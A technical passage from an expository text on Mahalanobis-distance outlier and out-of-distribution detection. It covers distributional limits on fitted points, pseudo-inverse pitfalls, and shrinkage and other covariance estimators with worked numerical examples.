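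The Beta law describes each fitted point separately, but the fitted distances also constrain one another, because their sum is always (n − 1)p. The sum of (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(xᵢ − x̄) equals the trace of S⁻¹Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. Since Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ is (n − 1)S, this is the trace of (n − 1) times the p × p identity matrix, which is (n − 1)p. If one fitted point moves farther out, the others must on average come closer. Cerioli, Farcomeni and Riani (2013), in *Robust distances for outlier-free goodness-of-fit testing*, point out that ordinary tests for whether data are Gaussian become too lenient if they treat the distances as independent draws from the Beta distribution.

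The Beta distribution is still useful for judging a whole data set. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) uses it to decide how many points to discard as outliers. The method compares the observed distances in each cluster with the Beta distribution and picks the number of outliers that gives the closest match.

### A ceiling on the distance of fitted points

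A Beta-distributed variable never exceeds 1, so the D² of a point used to fit the mean and covariance never exceeds (n − 1)²/n. This limit also holds for non-Gaussian data.

With a single feature, if one point deviates from the sample mean by a, the other n − 1 deviations must add up to −a. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and then it is a²/(n − 1). The total sum of squares is therefore at least a² + a²/(n − 1) = a²n/(n − 1), and the sample variance is at least a²n/(n − 1)². Dividing a² by the sample variance gives at most (n − 1)²/n.

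With several features, D² is the point's largest squared standardized deviation along any direction, and the maximum occurs along S⁻¹(x − x̄). Projecting the data onto any direction gives a single feature, so the single-feature limit also applies to D². *Bounds for the largest Mahalanobis distance* (2006) proves the limit by a different route and shows that data can reach it.

With 10 samples, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a fitted point cannot exceed 8.1. The 97.5% chi-squared cutoff for three features is 9.35, so a detector with this cutoff cannot flag any of the 10, even if one of them is a typing error a million times too large. Nkurunziza and Vermeire (2014) describe the same effect for a single feature. With 10 samples or fewer, no value can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean if the mean and standard deviation are calculated from data that include that value.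 With 50 features the cutoff is 71.4, so the detector needs at least 74 samples before it can flag a fitted point.

The ceiling compresses the differences between outliers. With 10 samples, leaving a point out when estimating the mean and covariance matrix raises its D² from 7 to 57, or from 8 to 711. The correct cutoff for points included in the fit accounts for this compression. For 10 samples and three features, the cutoff from the Beta distribution is 6.2.

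*Appropriate critical values when testing for a single multivariate outlier* shows that a previously recommended formula, based on the F distribution, is unsuitable for points that were used to estimate the mean and covariance. It illustrates the difference with laboratory results from 10 patients, with five variables each. For data of that size, the old formula gives a D² cutoff of about 45 at the 5% level for each point, although no fitted point's D² can exceed 8.1. The corrected formula gives a cutoff of 7.2.

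### What the pseudo-inverse does

When S is singular, software often uses the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse. This keeps the terms yᵢ²/λᵢ in the eigen form of D² for the non-zero eigenvalues and drops the rest. The calculation then runs without an error, but the result can be useless.

When p = n − 1 and no point is redundant, all the points used to fit the mean and covariance have the same squared Mahalanobis distance, D². Their average D² is (n − 1)p/n = (n − 1)²/n, which is also the maximum for any fitted point, so every point's D² must equal the average. With more features, the pseudo-inverse works within the n − 1 directions that the data cover, and the same argument applies. Pires and Branco prove this result and show that the distance between any two fitted points is also constant. After whitening, every such data set of n points therefore has the same shape: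 an equilateral triangle for three points, a regular tetrahedron for four, and so on. Without outside information, nobody can tell from these distances which point is an outlier.

When D² is computed with the pseudo-inverse, it ignores how far a new point is from the mean in any direction in which the samples didn't vary. For example, the samples (0, 0, 5), (2, 0, 5) and (1, 3, 5) have a mean of (1, 1, 5), and each has a D² of 4/3. A new input of (1, 1, 500) has a D² of 0, the lowest possible value, because it differs from the mean only in the third feature, which is the same in all three samples.

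In the earlier example of two correlated features, the D² of (2, −2) grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, but at exactly 1 the pseudo-inverse makes it 0. The pseudo-inverse ignores any deviation in a direction where the reference data never vary, even though such a deviation may be the clearest sign of novelty.

Methods designed for many features can have the same geometric problem. Pires and Branco tested five published outlier detectors on 500 simulated Gaussian data sets, modelled on a study of colon tissue with 2,000 genes. In a group of 40 tissue samples, each detector should have flagged one sample on average, but the median number flagged ranged from 2 to 17 across the detectors. With only five randomly chosen genes, the medians for the two worst detectors fell from 12 and 17 to 2. These two detectors search for directions in which a sample stands apart from the rest.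 With n samples and at least n − 1 features, every sample has a direction in which it stands apart while all the others coincide, so the search always succeeds.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate hurts a chatbot's ability to recognize requests that fit none of the purposes it was trained for. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on 60 example requests, five for each purpose, and used its 768 features to compute D². They then kept the model fixed and changed only the number of requests used to estimate the covariance matrix. Increasing that number from 60 to about 30,000 raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.9% and lowered the FPR95 from 75% to 5%.

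A model trained on 60 examples produced features good enough for almost perfect detection, and the covariance estimate limited the detector. Talur and colleagues blame the singular matrix and the pseudo-inverse. Their results suggest that singularity is only part of the explanation, since most of the improvement came within the first 400 requests, when the 768 by 768 matrix was still singular. Those requests probably already covered most of the directions that mattered. In practice, a user would not have even 400 requests. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the covariance estimate S with a simple invertible matrix.

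### Simulations with 2,000 features

Image networks commonly produce one or two thousand features, and a typical training set has 500 to 5,000 images per class. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) examines whether D² can work under these conditions, first with simulated data and then with real images.

Maciejewski and colleagues simulated normal data as Gaussian, with uncorrelated features of variance 1. They drew n points to estimate the mean and covariance matrix and another n for testing. With 2,000 features and 5,000 samples, the typical distance D of a new normal point is about 58 under the F distribution, compared with 45 for a point used in the fit. They concluded that a detector could recognize an OOD input only if the input's distance exceeded about 62. With 20,000 samples, this limit fell to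 50.

They then shifted the test data by 8 standard deviations to create OOD inputs. With 5,000 samples, the distances of normal and OOD inputs overlapped heavily. They measured the separation with Welch's t statistic, which rose from 39 with 5,000 samples to 154 with 50,000. Most of this increase came from using ten times as many test points, because t grows with the square root of their number. Dividing t by that square root gives 0.55 and 0.69, which correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%.

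Even with the true mean and covariance matrix, the detector would reach an AUROC of only 76%, because a shift of 8 adds 64 to D², while the D² of normal points has a standard deviation of 63 around its mean of 2,000. Most of the difficulty in this simulation comes from the number of features, whereas Maciejewski and colleagues attribute the failure on near OOD inputs to estimation error. With a shift of 32, which adds 1,024 to D², the detector separated the two groups clearly despite the estimation error.

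In another simulation, the normal data formed two clusters in up to 2,000 dimensions, and the detector used one covariance matrix for both. With 1,000 training points per cluster and 2,000 features, its AUROC was about 50%, no better than chance. This is expected because 2,000 points measured from two cluster means give a matrix of rank 1,998 at most. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with that around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per cluster, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was much closer to that of the local outlier factor.

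This comparison favours the local outlier factor because that method uses ordinary distance, which is already the right measure when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The researchers also tested a case where correlation matters, in which 1,000 of the 2,000 features had correlations of 0.5 in the normal data and none in the OOD data. With 20,000 samples and the same shift of 8, t rose from 95 to 1,278, which means almost complete separation. A usable estimate of the correlations therefore helps a great deal when OOD inputs do not follow them.

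### Results on image features

For the tests on real images, Maciejewski and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes with 5,000 training images each, and a DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 each. The ResNet gave 2,048 features and the DenseNet gave 1,664. The OOD inputs were random noise, photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set), and images from the CIFAR set that the network was not trained on.

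They compared five scores, each measured from the nearest class. Euclidean distance uses no covariance matrix, and standardized Euclidean distance uses only the variances. One Mahalanobis version estimates a separate covariance matrix for every class, and the other uses a tied covariance, a single matrix pooled from all classes. The fifth score is the local outlier factor. The table gives the AUROC in per cent:

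| Normal data | OOD data | Euclidean | Standardized Euclidean | Mahalanobis, tied | Mahalanobis, per class | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 98.8 | 94.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
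| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 73.4 |

Both Mahalanobis versions detected noise perfectly. Plain Euclidean distance beat both of them on the near OOD images, where each CIFAR set served as the OOD data for the other, and on house numbers with the CIFAR-10 network. Standardized Euclidean distance was the best score for house numbers with the CIFAR-100 network, but it was unreliable elsewhere. With the CIFAR-10 network, its FPR95 on pure noise was 54%. The researchers concluded that no method was best overall. They trained only one network per data set, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

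The per-class version clearly had estimation error. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 classes, the t statistic for the gap between training and test images was 40 with separate covariance matrices, 8.8 with the tied matrix, and 8.9 with Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance has no covariance matrix to estimate, so pooling the classes had removed nearly all of the extra gap.

But the tied version did worst on both near OOD tests. It used 50,000 images to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features, so p/n was about 0.04, which should reduce the separation by only about 2%. A shortage of samples cannot explain why its AUROC was 78.2% when Euclidean distance reached 87.4%. A more likely reason is that the covariance matrix, even when accurate, gives high weight to directions that do not distinguish these images.

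In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz compared variants of the distance across many newer, large pretrained image models. They found that performance still varied widely with the model and could change substantially with the pretraining data and later fine-tuning.

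## Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

Shrinkage mixes S with a simple invertible matrix, called the target, whose weight ρ is called the shrinkage intensity. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, found the best weight for one target and a way to estimate that weight from the data. Ledoit and Wolf (2022), in *The Power of (Non-)Linear Shrinking*, list uses of the method ranging from cancer research to finding anomalous pixels in images. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) applies it to Mahalanobis distances computed on neural network features.

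### The best weight

The target is μI, where I is the identity matrix and μ is the average of the p true variances. It gives every direction the same variance and every pair of features a correlation of zero. The shrunken matrix is

Σ* = ρμI + (1 − ρ)S.

Ledoit and Wolf choose ρ to minimize the expected squared error E‖Σ* − Σ‖². Here ‖A‖² is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries of A) divided by p, so that the identity matrix has norm 1. The best ρ depends on α² = ‖Σ − μI‖², the squared distance of the true matrix from the target, and β² = E‖S − Σ‖², the expected squared error of S.

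The error of the mixture is

Σ* − Σ = ρ(μI − Σ) + (1 − ρ)(S − Σ).

Squaring this gives one term for each part and a cross term. The first part is a fixed matrix and S − Σ averages to zero, so the cross term is zero on average, which leaves

E‖Σ* − Σ‖² = ρ²α² + (1 − ρ)²β².

Setting the derivative 2ρα² − 2(1 − ρ)β² to zero gives

ρ* = β²/(α² + β²).

Most of the weight goes to the target when S is noisy, because β² is large, and stays on S when the true variances differ a lot, because α² is large. At the best weight ρ*, the expected squared error is α²β²/(α² + β²). This is lower than the error of S by the fraction ρ*, so a best weight of 0.7 on the target cuts the error by 70%. The derivation needs only finite fourth moments, since β² involves the variances of products of two features, so the data don't have to be Gaussian.

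### Estimating the weight from data

ρ* can't be computed directly because α² and β² depend on the unknown Σ. Ledoit and Wolf use the fact that α² + β² equals E‖S − μI‖², the expected squared distance between S and the target, which is easy to estimate. They estimate β² as they would the error of any average. If the mean is known and already subtracted, S is the average of n matrices xxᵀ, one per sample, and the more these matrices differ from one another, the larger the estimated error.

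The steps are:

1. Compute m, the average of the diagonal entries of S. This estimates μ.
2. Compute d² = ‖S − mI‖². This estimates α² + β².
3. Compute ‖xxᵀ − S‖² for every sample, add up the results and divide by n². Call this b², but reduce it to d² if it is larger. This estimates β².
4. Use the weight b²/d² on mI and the rest on S.

For example, take the four samples (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a known mean of zero. S has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, so m = 2.5 and d² = (1.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 2.25. For each sample, ‖xxᵀ − S‖² is 8.5, so b² = 4 × 8.5/16 = 2.125. The weight on the target is 2.125/2.25, or 94%. Shrinkage reduces the correlation from 0.6 to 0.03 because four samples are too few to estimate it reliably.

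### What happens as p and n grow together

In classical theory, p stays fixed while n grows, so the best weight goes to zero and shrinkage stops mattering. Ledoit and Wolf let p grow with n while p/n stays bounded, and prove that their estimator then converges to the best mixture Σ*. In the limit, no other combination of I and S has a smaller expected error, even one chosen with full knowledge of Σ.

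These proofs do not require normality, but they do require that the eighth moments of the data along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix stay bounded on average, and that products of uncorrelated variables be nearly uncorrelated with one another. Gaussian and other elliptical data satisfy the second condition. In simulations with 20 Gaussian features and 40 samples, shrinkage reduced the error by 49.3%, compared with 50% in theory. The results changed very little with non-Gaussian data.

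The shrinkage estimator can converge to the best mixture of the sample covariance and the target without converging to Σ. Ledoit and Wolf compare estimating a covariance matrix for 100 features from 200 observations to estimating a single variance from two observations. Shrinkage also does not protect against outliers in the reference data, although some robust estimators include it as a step.

Bartz and Müller, in *Generalizing Analytic Shrinkage for Arbitrary Covariance Structures*, found that the eighth-moment condition implies that the largest eigenvalue grows no faster than the fourth root of p. In stock returns, handwritten digits, spoken letters and brain recordings, however, it grew roughly in proportion to p. They prove that the estimated weight is still accurate under a weaker condition, but in data like these the best weight goes to zero. The target fits a few dominant directions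 so badly that the other directions get hardly any shrinkage. With 150 days of returns on 1,200 US stocks, the weight on the target was only 0.09. Bartz and Müller therefore propose shrinking only the other directions, which raised the weight to 0.75 and lowered the risk of the resulting portfolios by 14%.

### The effect on D²

Shrinkage towards μI leaves the eigenvectors of S unchanged and moves each eigenvalue λᵢ to ρμ + (1 − ρ)λᵢ. Large eigenvalues come down towards the average and small ones go up. In the eigen form, the squared distance becomes

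D² = y₁²/(ρμ + (1 − ρ)λ₁) + … + yₚ²/(ρμ + (1 − ρ)λₚ).

No denominator can be smaller than ρμ, so a tiny eigenvalue can no longer make the distance arbitrarily large. The distance now also includes directions in which the samples never varied. For the earlier samples (0, 0, 5), (2, 0, 5) and (1, 3, 5), the pseudo-inverse gave the input (1, 1, 500) a D² of 0. With a weight of 0.1 on the target, its D² is about 1.8 million. The shrunken D² does not follow the chi-squared or F distribution, so the threshold should come from held-out normal data.

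The shrunken eigenvalues are less spread out than the true ones. Ledoit and Wolf explain that this is right for squared error, because the sample eigenvectors point in the wrong directions. Along a wrong direction, the true variance mixes large and small variances, so it is closer to the average. They also note that if some true eigenvalues are close to zero and p/n is not small, the data cannot correct the target's assumption that no feature is nearly a combination of the others. This is a problem for a novelty detector, which should flag points that break such a relationship.

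### An example with 50 features

Suppose the reference data are Gaussian with a known mean and consist of 25 independent pairs of standardized features. Within each pair the correlation is 0.9, as in the first worked example. Half of the 50 true eigenvalues are then 1.9 and half are 0.1, so μ = 1 and α² = 0.9² = 0.81. For Gaussian data, the sampling error is

β² = (Tr(Σ²) + Tr(Σ)²)/(np),

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Here this gives (90.5 + 2,500)/(50n), or 51.8/n.

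With 25 samples, β² is 2.07 and ρ* is 2.07/2.88, or about 0.72. Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error from 2.07 for S to 0.58. But a direction with a true variance of 0.1 gets an estimated variance of about 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.75, so a deviation along it contributes only about a seventh of what it should to D². If one pair of features has the values (2, −2) and all other features are at their means, the true D² is 80 and the shrunken D² is about 11.

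With 500 samples, ρ* is about 0.11 and the estimated variance is about 0.20, still twice the true value. The same point gets a D² of about 40.

To see what this does to detection, take an ordinary normal point and shift it by six true standard deviations along one eigen-direction. With the true covariance matrix, this adds 36 to D². The D² of normal points has a standard deviation of 10, so the shift amounts to 3.6 of these standard deviations. The table gives the approximate figure for each matrix:

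| Matrix used in D² | Shift where the true variance is 0.1 | Shift where the true variance is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True Σ | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| S, 500 samples | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Shrunken, 500 samples | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Shrunken, 25 samples | 0.4 | 4.8 |

With 25 samples, S has no inverse, and shrinkage makes it possible to compute a distance. Shrinkage also improves detection along high-variance directions. But the detector barely responds when two tightly correlated features stop varying together, and changing the threshold cannot fix this. With 500 samples, the shrunken matrix still has a lower squared error than S, but S is clearly better at detecting a broken correlation.

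Talur and colleagues compared several covariance estimates on their chatbot data, again with five example requests per purpose. The table gives the AUROC in per cent:

| Data set | Requests | S with pseudo-inverse | Variances only | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad purposes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
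| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

Shrinkage was much better than the pseudo-inverse with few requests. But a fixed weight of 0.1 did as well as the Ledoit–Wolf weight, and ignoring all correlations did nearly as well. With 60 requests, at least 708 of the 768 directions have a sample variance of zero. Shrinkage gives all of these directions the same estimated variance, ρμ, so changing the weight mostly rescales D² without reordering the inputs.

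On the full ROSTD data, an unshrunken covariance matrix estimated from about 30,000 requests reached 98.9%, so shrinkage with 60 requests closed about two thirds of the gap to that result. With 1,500 requests from CLINC150, shrinkage no longer helped.

### Oracle approximating shrinkage

Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, found a better way to estimate the weight for Gaussian data. In that case ρ* depends on Σ only through Tr(Σ) and Tr(Σ²). Their oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) estimator starts from a guess for Σ, computes the weight that would be best if the guess were right, uses this weight to form a new guess, and repeats. (The "oracle" is an imaginary user who knows Σ.) They prove that the process converges to

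ρ = ((1 − 2/p)Tr(S²) + Tr(S)²) / ((n + 1 − 2/p)(Tr(S²) − Tr(S)²/p)),

or to 1 if this is larger than 1.

OAS helps most when the data are Gaussian and n is much smaller than p. The Ledoit–Wolf weight depends on how much xxᵀ varies between samples, which is hard to estimate from only a few. With a single sample there is no variation to measure, so Ledoit–Wolf puts no weight on the target, while OAS puts all the weight on it. In simulations with 100 features and 6 to 30 samples, Chen and colleagues found that OAS came very close to the oracle's error and clearly beat Ledoit–Wolf when n was small, but the difference disappeared as n grew.

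The advantage of OAS over Ledoit–Wolf can also disappear when the features are strongly correlated. In one such case with 20 samples, the errors were 475.3 for OAS and 475.6 for Ledoit–Wolf. A third estimator, which averages the Ledoit–Wolf estimate over all Gaussian data sets with the same S, had a slightly lower error of 472.8. Chen and colleagues prove that this third estimator is never worse than Ledoit–Wolf for Gaussian data, but they have no such proof for OAS. Heavy-tailed data are a more serious concern because their sampling error is larger than the Gaussian formula predicts, so OAS will tend to shrink too little.

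Software may use a slightly different formula. For example, scikit-learn's `oas` function omits the 2/p terms because they are negligible when p is large. *Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (2024) extends OAS to data with an unknown mean.

In the example with 50 features and 25 samples, OAS gives a shrinkage weight of about 0.72 and Ledoit–Wolf about 0.69. OAS is closer to ρ*, but it has the same weakness as Ledoit–Wolf in low-variance directions, because shrinking by ρ* itself causes that weakness.

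### Is squared error the right loss?

Ledoit and Wolf minimize the squared error in Σ, but a detector uses Σ⁻¹. In the 25-sample example, a true variance of 0.1 is estimated as about 0.75, and a true variance of 1.9 as about 1.25. Both estimates are off by 0.65, so they contribute equally to the squared error in Σ. In Σ⁻¹, the first error is 1/0.1 − 1/0.75 ≈ 8.7 and the second is only about 0.27, so the first contributes about a thousand times more to the squared error.

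One reply is to minimize a different loss. In *Shrinkage estimation of large covariance matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf (2021) derived the best corrected eigenvalues for a dozen losses, correcting each eigenvalue separately (nonlinear shrinkage). Suppose a sample eigenvector lies halfway between a true direction with variance 1.9 and one with variance 0.1. Minimizing squared error on Σ gives the true variance along that eigenvector, 1.0. Minimizing squared error on Σ⁻¹ gives 0.19. Minimizing ‖Σ⁻¹Σ̃ − I‖², where Σ̃ is the estimate, gives 0.105. This last loss emphasizes accuracy in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

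But some losses that use the inverse lead to the same corrections as squared error on Σ. One is the inverse Stein loss, Tr(Σ̃⁻¹Σ) − log|Σ̃⁻¹Σ|. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the average log density of new normal points under a Gaussian model, which is a sensible aim for a detector.

The two losses give the same result only if each eigenvalue gets its own correction, and with a single weight ρ their results can differ a lot. In the 50-feature example with 500 samples, the inverse Stein loss is smallest at a weight of about 0.02 instead of 0.11. The shift along a tight direction then amounts to 3.1 standard deviations instead of 2.0. With 25 samples, the best weight under this loss is about 0.5, and the shift still amounts to only 0.4 standard deviations. Changing the loss therefore matters when there are enough samples to estimate the tight directions, but it can't make up for having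 too few.

Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, minimize the error in D² itself, for the worst test point at a fixed distance from the mean. They assume that the data vary along a few directions and that measurement noise adds the same variance in all directions. Their method corrects the large eigenvalues and gives all other directions a weight of zero. If the noise variance is 1, it cannot recover any direction whose signal variance is √(p/n) or less. Discarding directions suits their purpose of measuring distances within the signal, but it suits novelty detection less well, because an input that departs from the normal data only along discarded directions gets a D² of zero.

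More recent work also matches the loss function to the estimate's intended use. *SCOPE* (2025) estimates the covariance matrix and its inverse jointly, and *Empirical Bayes data integration for multi-response regression* (2026) derives shrinkage rules for a family of losses that includes squared error on the inverse covariance matrix.

### Units and the choice of target

Unlike the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, the distance with an identity target depends on the units of measurement. For example, if two uncorrelated lengths in centimetres each have variance 1 and the target has a fixed weight of 0.1, a deviation of ten standard deviations on the first length adds 100 to D². If the second length is instead recorded in tenths of a millimetre, its variance becomes 10,000 and μ becomes about 5,000. The estimated variance of the first length then rises to about 501, so the same deviation adds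 only about 0.2.

Bartz and Müller saw a similar effect in brain recordings. They used 427 features from 61 electrodes and a linear classifier based on the inverse covariance matrix, and added noise to one randomly chosen electrode. Without shrinkage, accuracy stayed at 92.3% however strong the noise was. With Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, it fell from 92.4% to 73.8%, probably because the noise raised μ so much that even a small weight on the target overwhelmed the smaller variances. Their method, which does not shrink the dominant directions, stayed at about 93%.

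The usual fix is to standardize every feature first. For a given shrinkage weight, this is the same as shrinking S towards its own diagonal, so each feature keeps its variance and only the correlations shrink. The features' units then no longer matter.

Even with standardized features, the effect of shrinkage depends on how the data are recorded. The features in the 50-feature example are already standardized, yet shrinkage lowers the D² of the point (2, −2) from 80 to about 11. If the analyst instead records the sum and difference of each pair, the new features are uncorrelated. Standardizing them and then shrinking, even with the same weight of 0.72, leaves the D² at about 80. A user who knows which features should move together can therefore preserve much of the detector's sensitivity by using their differences as features.

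Such knowledge can also inform the choice of target. According to Ledoit and Wolf's 2022 review, a good target is as close as possible to Σ and has few parameters to estimate. For stock returns, they recommend targets that give all pairs of stocks the same correlation or derive the correlations from a common market factor. *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026) compares several of these targets, including the diagonal of S. In Bartz and Müller's test on US stocks, a market-factor target received a weight of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for the identity target, and lowered the portfolio risk by 11%.

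*Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation* (2026) builds targets by averaging S over the symmetries that the user expects in the data. If the user expects every rotation of the features to be a symmetry, the average is the identity target of Ledoit and Wolf. In the 50-feature example, if the user knows only that the 25 pairs are independent and alike, the average has the same two variances and the same correlation in every pair, and zeros elsewhere. With 25 samples, each of these three numbers is an average over 625 observed pairs, so the target would be close to Σ and preserve the correlation of 0.9.

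A target with the wrong structure would introduce its own errors, so the weight must account for how well the target fits. For general targets, Ledoit and Wolf's proof that their estimated weight converges covers only the case where p is fixed and n grows. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) also handles general targets, but chooses the weight by leaving out one sample at a time and checking the estimate against it.

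## Other ways to obtain an invertible covariance

The alternatives to linear shrinkage either change the sample eigenvalues in another way or assume that Σ has a simple structure. Each makes the detector less sensitive to some kind of deviation. The earlier example of 25 correlated pairs of features shows the differences. It has 25 "loose" directions with a variance of 1.9 and 25 "tight" ones with a variance of 0.1, and the point (2, −2) in one pair has a true D² of 80.

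### Loading the diagonal or dropping the correlations

The quickest fix is diagonal loading, which adds a small constant ε to every diagonal entry of S. Each eigenvalue λ becomes λ + ε. The result is a multiple of the matrix that linear shrinkage gives with a weight of ε/(m + ε) on the target, where m is the average sample variance, so the two methods rank inputs identically. With diagonal loading, though, the user picks ε by hand, and whether a value like 0.01 is small or large depends on the units of the features.

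Directions with a true variance far below ε lose most of their influence. When there are more features than samples, every direction in which the samples never varied gets the variance ε. If ε is very small, dividing by it makes these directions dominate D². The detector then ranks inputs almost entirely by their distance from the subspace that the samples span, a distance that the pseudo-inverse ignores.

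A more drastic option is to set all covariances to zero and keep only the variances. The matrix is then invertible as long as every feature varies, and it has only p entries to estimate. But the distance now ignores correlations, so (2, 2) and (2, −2) both get a D² of 8. The detector can still catch an input that is somewhat unusual on many features at once, but it misses one whose values are each ordinary and impossible in combination.

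### Principal components and the residual

Another option is to compute D² from only the k leading principal components, the directions with the largest sample variances. This discards the small eigenvalues that cause the numerical trouble, but the detector then misses any novelty in their directions. In the example with k = 25 and plenty of samples, the detector keeps the sum of each pair and drops the difference. The point (2, −2) then gets a D² close to 0, which is even worse than ignoring the correlations.

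The remedy is to add the distance from the subspace back in:

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + … + yₖ²/λₖ + r²/σ².

Here r is the length of the part of x − μ that lies outside the subspace, and σ² is the average variance along the discarded directions. Engineers who monitor industrial processes often chart the two parts separately, as T² and Q. Adding them as above is equivalent to replacing the p − k smallest eigenvalues with their average. In the example this brings D² back to nearly 80, because the discarded variances are all equal. If they differ, the detector reacts too weakly along the discarded directions with the least variance and too strongly along those with the most.

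The estimate of σ² should come from held-out data, because with k = n − 1 every point used in the fit lies exactly in the subspace and has a residual of zero.

### Factor models and sparse inverses

A factor model assumes that a few hidden variables produce all the correlations:

Σ = LLᵀ + Ψ,

where L is a p by k table of the features' dependence on the k factors, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with the remaining variance of each feature. The matrix is invertible if every entry of Ψ is positive. With 50 features and three factors, the model has 197 free numbers instead of 1,275. It suits data with a few common causes, such as sensors that all respond to the load on one engine. It misses correlations that involve only a couple of features. In the example, three factors can represent at most three of the 25 pairs, and in any other pair (2, −2) gets a D² of 8.

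The graphical lasso assumes instead that most entries of Σ⁻¹ are zero. For Gaussian data, a zero means that two features are independent once the values of all the others are known. The method chooses the matrix Θ, its estimate of Σ⁻¹, that maximizes

log|Θ| − Tr(SΘ) − κ × (sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries of Θ).

The first two terms measure how well Θ fits the data under a Gaussian model, and the penalty κ pushes small entries of Θ to exactly zero.

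The 50-feature example suits this method well because only 25 of the 1,225 pairs of features are related. With 25 samples, however, chance correlations between unrelated features reach about 0.6, and κ has to be that large to remove them all. The same penalty lowers the real correlations from 0.9 to about 0.3, so the D² of (2, −2) is only about 11, no better than with linear shrinkage. The user can instead use the graphical lasso only to find the related pairs, and then re-estimate their correlations without the penalty. D² then returns to roughly 80 with the same 25 samples.

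This success depends on recording the right features. Ledoit and Wolf (2022), in *Quadratic shrinkage for large covariance matrices*, object that sparse estimators rely on prior information about the axes that nobody can verify in practice. Rotating the features generally removes the zeros, so sparsity is easier to defend for physical sensors than for neural network activations. Sparse estimators also miss weak relationships spread over many features.

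### Nonlinear shrinkage

*Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators* (2024) lists Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage estimators among the most common choices for users who know nothing about the structure of Σ. The later, nonlinear versions still keep the sample eigenvectors but correct each eigenvalue individually.

For squared error, the best corrected value is the true variance along each sample eigenvector. This depends on the unknown Σ, but Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, estimate it with the help of the Marchenko–Pastur equation. In its general form, the equation predicts the sample eigenvalues from any set of true ones. It describes the sample eigenvalues by m(z), the average of 1/(λ − z) over all of them, where z is a complex number. With γ = p/n, m(z) equals the average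 of

1 / (τ(1 − γ − γz·m(z)) − z)

over the true eigenvalues τ. When γ is close to zero, this is just the average of 1/(τ − z), so the sample eigenvalues match the true ones. As γ grows, the extra terms spread the sample eigenvalues out. The 2012 method runs the equation backwards: a computer searches for the true eigenvalues whose predicted sample eigenvalues best fit the observed ones, and uses the solution to correct each eigenvalue. It required fewer features than samples, a restriction that *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) removed.

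Ledoit and Wolf (2020), in *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, found a formula that avoids the search. For p < n, the corrected eigenvalue is

d(λ) = λ / ([πγλ·f(λ)]² + [1 − γ − γλ·g(λ)]²).

Here f(λ) is the density of the sample eigenvalues at λ, and g(λ) is the average of 1/(t − λ) over the sample eigenvalues t. The method smooths both, because an unsmoothed average would become very large in magnitude whenever two eigenvalues nearly coincide. Distant eigenvalues have little effect. If most of the close neighbours of λ are larger, g is positive, which usually makes the denominator smaller and moves the eigenvalue up. If most are smaller, the eigenvalue moves down.

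In one of their examples, 2,500 true eigenvalues are 0.8 and 1,500 are 2, so the average is 1.25. Linear shrinkage raises a sample eigenvalue of 1.1 towards the average. Nonlinear shrinkage lowers it, because it most likely belongs to the cluster at 0.8. If all the true eigenvalues are 1, the formula returns 1 for every sample eigenvalue when p and n are large.

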